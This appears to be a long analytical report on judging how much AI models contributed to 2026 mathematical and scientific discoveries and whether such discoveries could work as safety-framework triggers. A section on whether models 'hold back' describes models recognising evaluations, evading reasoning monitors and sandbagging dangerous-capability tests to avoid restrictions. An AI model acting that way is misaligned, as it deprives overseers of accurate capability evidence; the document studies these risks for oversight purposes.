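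Other people and other AI systems also contributed. Alpöge had recognised OpenAI's proof about Landau-Siegel zeros as a version of Stepanov's argument without the repeated zeros, so part of the inspiration came from a competitor's model. His timeline of the main steps starts on 6 October, less than a week after the date on OpenAI's paper.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. On this evidence, the Riemann proof was a collaboration in which Alpöge set the direction and the model did much of the hardest technical work, including some of the inventing.

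But the evidence is weak for something so important. It consists mainly of the recollections of one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that built the model. Claude compiled the timeline. Alpöge also warns that for steps where Claude is the expert and he isn't, he is paraphrasing an AI-written summary that might make no sense. A company would most need to understand those steps before deciding whether the model could have managed without him.

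Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the work was the model's. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and rated the Riemann proof the least digested. Until mathematicians know which steps were difficult, they can't say whether the person or the model worked them out.

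The division of labour was clearer in an earlier, smaller result about the same function. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but on a related question about the function's zeros it raised the best known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product of the request. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work, and another employee, Eric Easley, produced a Lean version with Claude.

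The people in this case seem to have supplied a famous question, the existing literature and a final check. For a threshold about replacing researchers, the August result may be better evidence than the full proof in November, although it would not have met a trigger that named the Riemann hypothesis.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a two-year wait that starts only once a solution appears in a qualifying outlet. The wait had not begun because Alpöge had released only code; the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable. The delay was unrelated to whether an AI deserved the credit. The institute says it devised its rules for assigning credit when computers played a much smaller part in mathematics. It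 could not decide until the end of 2028 at the earliest who proved the hypothesis.

### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a way to compute it in expected time proportional to the number of links, but their method relies on random choices. For decades, nobody could prove that a method without randomness could match that speed.

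Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* on 23 November 2026. Scott Aaronson quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

Here the people came in mainly after the idea, the reverse of the Riemann case. Their statement also goes against their own interest, because academics build careers on credit for ideas and these three gave away credit for a result that would have made their reputations. That makes it more persuasive than the same statement from the company that sells the model.

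A report of "minimal" human intervention still leaves doubt about the AI's autonomy. It could mean a single prompt or a few well-placed remarks, and specialists may underrate a remark that seems obvious to them. Autonomy also depends on how many proofs the model produced. If the authors confirmed a single proof, they were acting as referees, whom any human researcher would also need, but if they had to find the one that worked among twenty, they were doing part of the research.

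### Aaronson–Ambainis

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture adds a further division, because the company that made the discovery did not build the model. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved the conjecture in early November 2026 with its own research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean has checked the proof, and Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through and understood it.

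The conjecture concerns polynomials whose many variables each equal 1 or −1. If such a polynomial has low degree, always lies between 0 and 1, and varies a reasonable amount, then at least one variable must influence it substantially. This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can estimate the quantum computer's answer on most random inputs, without exponentially more reads, by repeatedly finding and reading the most influential piece of input.

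The model, the startup's software and the computing time each deserve part of the credit for the proof. Their contributions aren't simply additive. The table uses invented figures for how many of ten problems are solved with the same computing budget.

| | Basic software | The startup's software |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0 | 2 |
| New model | 1 | 6 |

Switching to the new model adds one solution with the basic software but four with the startup's. Switching software adds two solutions with the older model and five with the new one. Averaging over the two possible orders of switching credits the model with 2.5 of the six added solutions and the software with 3.5, but these averages don't show how little either switch adds without the other.

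For a safety framework, it may not matter much exactly how much of a discovery came from the model and how much from the software around it, because the danger comes from what people can do with the model, including with software they build themselves. If a startup needed elaborate software to get a discovery out of Anthropic's model, Anthropic's own tests with simpler software may have underestimated the model's abilities. Developers should count the whole achievement when they judge what their model makes possible. The distinction matters more when they want to know whether the next model will be more dangerous, since better software can raise the abilities of models already in use.

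It is less clear who would have to act. Anthropic has a framework and controls the model, but the startup ran the experiment and knows what its staff and software contributed. A trigger confined to Anthropic's research would not cover the proof. If the trigger covered customers' results, Anthropic would need a way to learn about them, and customers might not want to reveal how their systems work. The startup could reasonably say that it did not train the model and cannot retrain or withdraw it.

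### A hypothesis in two days

The contribution of earlier publications can be the hardest to see, especially outside mathematics. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London tried it on a question they had already answered in unpublished laboratory work.

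The team had been studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by using viruses. A virus that infects bacteria has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the bacterium. Most such viruses infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the team had found the same pieces of DNA in very different species. After years of work, they had learned that these pieces of DNA make their own heads and combine them with tails from different viruses. The tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

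The researchers gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem and some background papers. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. Penadés told the BBC that the finding was not public, so the AI could not have looked it up. News reports contrasted the two days with about a decade of human work.

*New Scientist* reported the following month that the papers given to the system included one from 2023 in which Penadés's team had shown that this family of DNA "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the team thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell, but they later found that it could also use tails from outside the cell. The co-scientist had to drop or overlook that restriction, a much smaller step than working out the mechanism from scratch. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the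 magazine, adding that the system had put the pieces together.

Comparing two days with a decade was also misleading because the team had spent much of the decade on experiments. The AI proposed an explanation, but it took the experiments to show that it was correct. It would have been fairer to compare the AI with a biologist from another laboratory who had read the same papers and had two days to think.

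The result still matters for biological thresholds, because a person trying to build a weapon might benefit greatly from an AI that connects scattered published facts, even if none of the facts is new. But the more of the answer was already published, the weaker the evidence that the AI can do original research.

### Scales and logs

Some mathematicians have tried to make such claims comparable. Feng and colleagues propose grading each result on two scales. A letter records autonomy: H for mainly human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work by an AI. A number records significance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 2 for publishable research, 3 for a major advance and 4 for a landmark breakthrough. They graded none of their own results above 2.

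Applying the scales to the mathematical cases above takes some guesswork.

| Result | Plausible grade | What a full record could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | C4 | Which of the decisive ideas came from Claude |
| Bound on zeta zeros (August) | A2 or A3 | Whether staff gave any guidance after the first request |
| Minimum spanning trees | A3, on the authors' word | Who chose the problem, and how many attempts failed |
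| Aaronson–Ambainis | A3, if nobody steered the run | How much the startup's software directed the search |

The grades rate importance and autonomy separately, unlike a headline about a famous problem. A company could therefore set its threshold at, say, three results graded A3 or above. But C is so broad that it would include both a model that checked a mathematician's calculations throughout and one that found every idea after a mathematician had suggested where to look. A threshold for AI's ability to replace researchers needs to distinguish these two cases.

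Feng and colleagues also propose human–AI interaction cards, which show the important prompts and responses behind a result. A card is more useful than a grade because it lets readers judge for themselves whether a prompt gave away the idea. Cards work well for a conversation of ten messages, but for months of work like Alpöge's, somebody has to decide which exchanges were important, and that decision can be as contentious as the grade. The full transcript would be better evidence, but a company may want to keep it secret, as Anthropic did with the internal research successes it investigated in April.

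Terence Tao maintains a public wiki that logs AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate lists for solutions that AI systems produced by themselves, solutions to which people also contributed, searches that turned up existing solutions, and translations of known proofs into Lean. It includes partial and incorrect answers as well as successes, and an entry can change if someone later finds an older solution.

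The log has the weaknesses of any voluntary record. Contributors describe their own part, and people often don't report failed attempts. The log also depends on a small community that knows these problems well. A log of discoveries in AI research would be harder to keep, because the experts work for competing companies and much of the evidence is confidential. Even with specialists on the committee for the Yang–Mills proof, it took weeks to trace how the proof drew on earlier work.

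### Running it again without the hints

A record can show that a person gave a hint, but not whether the model needed it. Testers can check this directly by giving the same model the same problem without the hint. They could start with the problem alone, then add the general approach in a second set of runs and the key intermediate step in a third. If the model succeeds about as often without help as with it, the discovery is essentially its own, but if it succeeds only in the third set, the person supplied the decisive idea.

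Success in a rerun is easy to interpret, but failure isn't, because the model might have succeeded on another attempt. If it fails in all of n independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. The table gives this limit, along with the cost at FrontierMath Erdős's budget of $300 per run and at $1 million per run. The larger sum is conservative for the most famous problems, since OpenAI spent millions on Navier–Stokes.

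| Failed runs | Success rate could still be | Cost at $300 per run | Cost at $1 million per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $1,500 | $5 million |
| 10 | 26% | $3,000 | $10 million |
| 30 | 10% | $9,000 | $30 million |
| 100 | 3% | $30,000 | $100 million |

Reruns are therefore affordable for ordinary open problems and very expensive for the ones that attract headlines. A company could save money by giving the same hints to an older, weaker model. If that model also finds the proof, the proof probably came mostly from the hints. If it fails repeatedly, the new model must have contributed something that the old one couldn't.

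Because a long collaboration has no single hint to remove, testers could instead restart the model from saved points in the transcript and let it continue alone. If it usually finishes the proof from the end of the fourth week but never from the end of the third, something in the fourth week was decisive, and experts could read only that week's messages. This test requires a complete transcript, the original version of the model and the same software, so the company would have to save all three before it knew whether the work would lead anywhere.

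Some help is almost impossible to remove. The testers chose the problem because somebody had already solved it, so every rerun benefits from the knowledge that a solution exists. They can reduce this advantage by mixing the problem with unsolved ones and dividing the budget equally among them all. They also have to cut off internet access and use a model trained before the solution appeared. For the co-scientist, they could leave the 2023 paper out of the background material, but the model might still know it from training.

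Competition between AI companies sometimes produces something like a rerun without anyone arranging it. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof that VP ≠ VNP within hours of Anthropic's. Unless OpenAI began only after seeing Anthropic's proof, the result did not depend on one company's model or on one group of people. But both companies could have given their models substantial help, and both could draw on the same earlier papers.

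Nobody can run the opposite test, in which the people work without the AI, because Alpöge cannot forget what he learned from Claude and start again. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, which suggests that Claude made a large difference, but Alpöge also had OpenAI's October results to build on, which earlier mathematicians lacked.

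## Can developers or models game the trigger?

A company that keeps full transcripts and pays for reruns can work out how much its model contributed to a discovery, but it may prefer not to know or not to tell anyone. Its preference depends on what the trigger would require it to do. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast, and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A famous proof impresses investors, but an obligation to halt development would worry them. Milder consequences may hardly matter. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cyber risk that week, it still planned to release the model broadly, initially limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

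A developer may want to avoid a trigger or set it off, and can train a model narrowly for whatever the trigger measures. The model may also perform below its ability. The table compares how these pressures affect benchmarks and discovery milestones.

| Pressure | Benchmark | Discovery milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer wants to avoid the trigger | Test with basic tools and a small budget | Leave the problem alone, stop short, credit staff or keep the result private |
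| Developer wants publicity | Report the best of many runs, or train on similar questions | Overstate novelty or autonomy, or spend heavily on one famous problem |
| Developer trains narrowly for the measured field | The score rises more than the ability does | The result is real, but weaker evidence about other kinds of research |
| Model holds back | The score is lower than earlier models' scores would suggest | No result appears, which is normal for an open problem |

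### Staying below the trigger

The easiest way to avoid a discovery trigger is not to look for discoveries. People notice if a company stops reporting a benchmark it used for earlier models, but nobody expects a company to work on a particular open problem. The company can also choose how many problems to try. OpenAI's October release had results for about 9% of the problems its model had attempted. If a model has a 9% chance on each problem and the outcomes are independent, a company that tries 20 problems has a 97% chance of getting fewer than five results, while one that gives the same model 4,000 problems would expect about 360.

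A company can also avoid the trigger by stopping before the last step. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have solved only special cases of 27% of the problems in that release, or about 100. Partial results are normal in mathematics, so a company that published a special case and deliberately stopped there would look the same as one whose model got stuck.

If the trigger counts only results that an AI produced largely by itself, a company could avoid it by having a staff mathematician suggest an approach at the start, whether or not the model needed one. The company could then truthfully call the result a collaboration. A rerun without the suggestion could show that the model didn't need it, but the company would have to agree to run it.

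### Results without details

Finally, a company can withhold a result. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI did not release the results until 6 October. If a framework had required action after 50 solved problems, then for 15 days outsiders would have had only OpenAI's word that its model had passed that number.

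After OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company but has no power over the company's decisions, and its members are unpaid. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing restricting their public statements or whom they consult, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". Those requirements would still matter for a trigger, because they might stop advisers from telling the public about an unpublished result.

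The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible and to explain how they came to use AI on each problem. It also asks a company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and to say how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. The table compares some of these requests with what OpenAI released a week later.

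| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three per result |
| Number of comparable problems the models failed to solve | Statistics on attempts, covering about 4,000 problems |
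| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |

AGMAI wanted this information for the sake of mathematics, but anyone applying a safety framework would need much the same information to judge how much a discovery cost and how much people contributed to it. OpenAI supplied prompts for fewer than 3% of the results, so outsiders cannot check how much help the other prompts gave the model. OpenAI said it was looking into repositories hosted by the mathematical community and would improve later releases.

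AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the group's position. OpenAI had argued in the release that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences. A framework that relied on mathematical discoveries would strengthen OpenAI's argument, because a company that did as AGMAI asked would lose that evidence about its unreleased models. The company could also cite AGMAI's request as a respectable reason for not running the tests.

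### When secrecy is justified

Unlike most theorems about prime numbers, a weakness in widely used encryption may be harmful to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic could publish both because neither affected any system in use.

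Outsiders could confirm the HAWK attack fairly easily. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed, and experts often need to confirm such improvements even when there is a Lean proof.

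Anthropic and OpenAI handled later findings differently from earlier ones. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

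*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing the matter privately with the government since the summer. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government was alarmed and asked them to pause this research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

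OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in such research. Others doubt that secrecy will work for long. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

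Both sides of that dispute can accept that the companies should not have published working attacks. But the case is a serious problem for any trigger that relies on public results. Such a trigger could have fired in July for attacks that threatened no system in use, then missed the more important findings for months. Discoveries about cyber or biological weapons are the most relevant to a dangerous-capability threshold, and developers have the best reasons to hide them. Without the discovery dates, outsiders also cannot tell whether a company strengthened its safeguards in time.

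A pause in research can also hide a model's abilities. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, so stopping the research may also stop some of that testing. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company stopped at a government's request or to avoid a trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding sensible safeguards against such use of their models, but these also make customers less likely to make a discovery that would reveal the ability.

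For such fields, a company would have to act on results it keeps private, and perhaps announce only that a trigger had fired. Even that announcement could do harm. On 2 December the NSA and technology companies announced that some important cryptography was weaker than people had believed, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

### Can a company fake a discovery?

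A company cannot fake a correct proof of a correctly stated theorem, but the proofs it releases may contain errors at first. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These withdrawals and repairs affect less than 5% of the 372 problems, and independent checkers can find such errors without OpenAI's help.

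Other claims about a discovery, such as whether it is new or how autonomously the model worked, are easier to get wrong and harder to check. In 2025, an OpenAI executive presented published solutions to Erdős problems as new. Specialists corrected the claim quickly because the earlier papers were public, but evidence about a model's autonomy is usually private.

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, for example, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer a further question about training. This does not establish that the drafts reached the model. If they did, the model would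 have appeared more original than it was, much as a benchmark score is misleading when a model has trained on the questions. Rerunning the problem without hints would not expose this, because the model would have learned the hints in training. Only OpenAI has the records that could show whether this happened.

A discovery can also give a misleading picture of what a model does routinely if it took an unusual amount of computation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If every agent ran for the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, nearly 300,000 times the three hours of ChatGPT Pro used for an average October result. The two kinds of hour are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the Navier–Stokes proof should not count as routine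 work for the model.

Whether heavy spending on a showpiece result causes a false alarm depends on the threshold. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds require a model to replace researchers at a comparable cost, and a result that cost millions may be poor evidence of that. For a threshold about attacks by a wealthy government, the expensive result could be better evidence than a cheap test, because that government could spend as much. Judging the evidence in either case requires the company to disclose the cost, and a company that wants publicity has little reason to disclose a high one.

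### Training for the measured field

Training a model narrowly for a benchmark can raise its score without much improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If a model trained to prove theorems settles an open conjecture, it can prove difficult theorems, but its success is weaker evidence of other abilities, such as automating AI research, than it would be without that specialized training.

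In the earlier invented example, solving an open problem raised the estimated probability that a model was above the AI research threshold from 10% to 25%, assuming that a model below the threshold had a 30% chance of solving it. If narrow training raised that chance to 80%, a solution would raise the estimate only to 11%.

A developer could satisfy a trigger through narrow training without intending to. Mathematics is attractive for training because computers can check the answers, so a company may concentrate on it for ordinary commercial reasons. A trigger that required discoveries in several unrelated fields would be harder to satisfy this way, but it would probably also fire later.

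### Can a model hold back?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In separate experiments, researchers have got language models to sandbag by doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on other tests. Some models have also underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. These experiments don't show how often models sandbag in practice.

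Real research is probably harder for a model to recognise as a test. It has no standard format or answer key, and a model that works for the company's researchers every day may have no way to tell which project counts as evidence. This advantage shrinks if a framework names the problems that would set off the trigger, because models learn from public documents, including published safety frameworks. A model asked to prove a named conjecture could then know what would follow from a proof. A trigger that covers any important result in a field gives the model less to recognise.

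If a model did decline to make a discovery, the company might well not notice, because models usually fail at open problems even when they try. With the 3% chance per problem assumed earlier, a model trying its best would solve none of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems about 13% of the time, so a score of zero would raise only moderate suspicion. If the model usually solved two and deliberately solved one, nobody could tell. Deliberate failure is easier to detect on a benchmark where models usually succeed. If earlier models' results suggest that a new model should answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly and it answers only 60, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

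Testers can make holding back riskier for the model by mixing in problems whose solutions are known but unpublished, as First Proof did. A model that fails on problems its predecessor solved reliably needs explaining. A model that makes no discoveries also looks suspicious if another company's model of similar ability keeps making them. None of these checks would catch a model that holds back only on the few problems that would count as milestones.

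### Counter-measures and their weaknesses

An independent body could choose the problems, which would prevent a company from picking easy ones for publicity or avoiding the ones its model can solve. The body would still have to guess which problems are hard, and independent experts could be difficult to find. Mathematicians who want companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models may not want to supply more problems, and many of the best judges of AI research work for the companies.

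A framework could also require the company to test every new model on the whole list of problems and record the failures. At Epoch AI's $300 per problem, a list of 68 would cost about $20,000 per model, a trivial amount for a leading company. At $1 million per problem, it would cost $68 million. A company that wanted its model to fail could still comply by giving it a small budget and poor software, so inspectors would have to see the logs as well as the results. For cryptography problems, required attempts could conflict with a government's request to stop.

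Confidential reporting to a regulator would cover results too dangerous to publish. The cryptography case is a partial precedent, since the companies told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation months before telling the public. Geo News reports that the NSA is considering requiring that it see any significant AI code-breaking results first. But the NSA breaks codes itself, so it may sometimes want to keep a weakness secret for reasons other than public safety. VandeHei approves of the cooperation but compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders cannot check whether such a regime applies a trigger consistently.

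A company could at least let others check the date of a sensitive discovery later by publishing a cryptographic hash of the record when it made the discovery. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the record's contents but that almost certainly no other document would match. Once the company released the record, anyone could confirm that it had existed when the hash was published. The hash would not show that the company had reported the discovery promptly or reported every discovery.

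Employees may be the only people who know about a missing report. Anthropic updated its policy against retaliation in early 2026, adding ways to report possible violations of its safety framework and a route for informal questions. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of investors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Both measures depend on someone recognising a violation, and choosing not to attempt a problem isn't a violation if the framework doesn't require the company to attempt it.

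California's SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A mathematician who saw an unreported proof might not qualify. The NSA's proposals could make reporting harder, because they include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work so that they could no longer read it. Those employees would struggle to tell an outside reviewer that the work had met a trigger.

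## When would discovery triggers have fired, and how could one be written?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a discovery trigger in force in 2025 or 2026, but the dates of discoveries and benchmark results show roughly how much warning one would have given. Three events can serve as reference points. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cyber risk in September 2026, and Anthropic determined on 10 November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold.

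### Dating the triggers

In early January 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 in Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems. Terence Tao judged that the AI systems had solved it more or less autonomously, though after some feedback on a first attempt. A trigger set for the first time AI solved an Erdős problem without a human proof idea would probably have fired then. A trigger that required a famous problem would have fired on 20 May, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture.

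A trigger for the first AI result in a leading journal would have fired on a bad result in November 2023, when *Nature* published A-Lab's claim to 41 new compounds. Chemists later rebutted the claim. A narrower trigger, covering only proofs in leading mathematics journals, could easily have fired too late. A journal that took six months to referee the unit-distance paper would have accepted it around 20 November 2026.

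The first Millennium Prize problem solved by AI was Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's proof on 8 September. The first that Anthropic solved was the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof late on Sunday 15 November and asked the chief executive whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to list its shares. He announced it on Friday 20 November, a day after the listing.

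If the odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath Tier 4 grew steadily between July 2025 and September 2026, the best score reached 50% around 20 January 2026 and 90% around 9 June. Both estimates are probably too early, because Epoch AI did not correct FrontierMath's faulty problems until June. If a third of Tier 4's problems were faulty, a model that solved all the valid problems would have scored about 67% before the correction.

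A trigger set at a time horizon of one working week (40 hours) could have fired on either of two dates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These results put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). On 5 March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had given METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A company that acted as soon as the interval included 40 hours would have moved more than eight months before one that waited for the central estimate to reach it.

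The table gives the number of days between each trigger and the reference events. It uses 1 October 2025 for METR's date and 15 September 2026 for OpenAI's designation, so the OpenAI figures could be off by about two weeks.

| Trigger | Date | Faster progress at Anthropic | OpenAI's Critical designation | Anthropic's determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Erdős problem solved by AI | About 6 January 2026 | 97 days after | 252 days before | 308 days before |
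| FrontierMath Tier 4 at 50% | 20 January 2026 or later | At least 111 days after | Up to 238 days before | Up to 294 days before |
| Horizon interval includes a working week | By 5 March 2026 | 155 days after | 194 days before | 250 days before |
| Unit-distance conjecture | 20 May 2026 | 231 days after | 118 days before | 174 days before |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 at 90% | 9 June 2026 or later | At least 251 days after | Up to 98 days before | Up to 154 days before |
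| First Millennium Prize problem (OpenAI) | 8 September 2026 | 342 days after | 7 days before | 63 days before |
| First Millennium Prize problem by Anthropic's model | 20 November 2026 | 415 days after | 66 days after | 10 days after |
| Horizon estimate reaches a working week | 20 November 2026 | 415 days after | 66 days after | 10 days after |

A Millennium Prize trigger that counted only results from Anthropic's own model would have fired ten days too late, or five days too late if the company had acted on the night Alpöge found the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 63 days before the determination, but a competitor's discovery is weaker evidence about Anthropic's models. The time horizon would have given Anthropic the longest warning from one of its own models, but only if the company had acted on the upper end of a very wide interval.

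For OpenAI, the Navier–Stokes proof and the Critical designation were so close together that the proof would have given almost no warning. The unit-distance result came about four months earlier. But a theorem about points in a plane was probably not evidence of hacking ability, and the order of events may only reflect that OpenAI's models were improving at many things at once.

All the triggers in the table fired after October 2025. The delay counts against them less than it seems to, because nobody could have seen the change of pace in October 2025. METR needed about a year of later results to measure it, and thinks factors other than AI played the larger role at first.

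### What hindsight does to the comparison

The leads and lags depend heavily on the reference date. Anthropic's determination records when the company made a decision, but METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Measured from 15 July, the Navier–Stokes proof changes from a 63-day lead to a 55-day lag, and the unit-distance result's lead shrinks from 174 days to 56.

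It is also easy to choose a good problem in hindsight. On 1 September OpenAI set its new model to work on all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. If a framework written in 2025 had named one of the six at random, the trigger would have had a one-in-six chance of firing before Anthropic's determination and a one-in-three chance by the end of November. P versus NP, which is still open, would have been a natural choice for a company worried about computing.

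Benchmark levels have the same problem. Forty hours looks like a sensible level now, but in January 2026 it seemed a long way off. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with only about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. That spring, the newsletter Understanding AI expected week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. A company that wanted a year's notice could reasonably have chosen 40 hours, but it would have had less than a year.

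The date when the working-week trigger would have fired is uncertain even in retrospect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would move the date by about 130 days. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% and make the date roughly 40 to 60 days earlier.

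Two company decisions are too few to estimate how often any of these triggers would give a false alarm. The history might also have been different if a trigger had been in force, because a company that expected a penalty for solving a famous problem might not have attempted one.

### Davidson's warning signs

Tom Davidson proposed a much fuller trigger in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note. Davidson's concern is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software here includes training methods, prompting and the tools around a model. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four.

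Davidson wants companies to pause development at either of two earlier warning signs, unless they already have suitable protections. The first is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, plausibly because of AI. In the halving example, this means an eightfold fall in the computation needed. The long window makes a few lucky months less likely to trigger it. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

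The second sign is meant to catch a sudden jump, which the first would miss. A company would give each new model perhaps ten AI research tasks, chosen so that a model able to triple the pace of progress would very likely pass them. If a model passed but the company doubted the result, it would pause, give a few employees access, and measure the effect on their productivity in a randomised trial. If it then decided to go ahead, it would review that decision monthly for six months.

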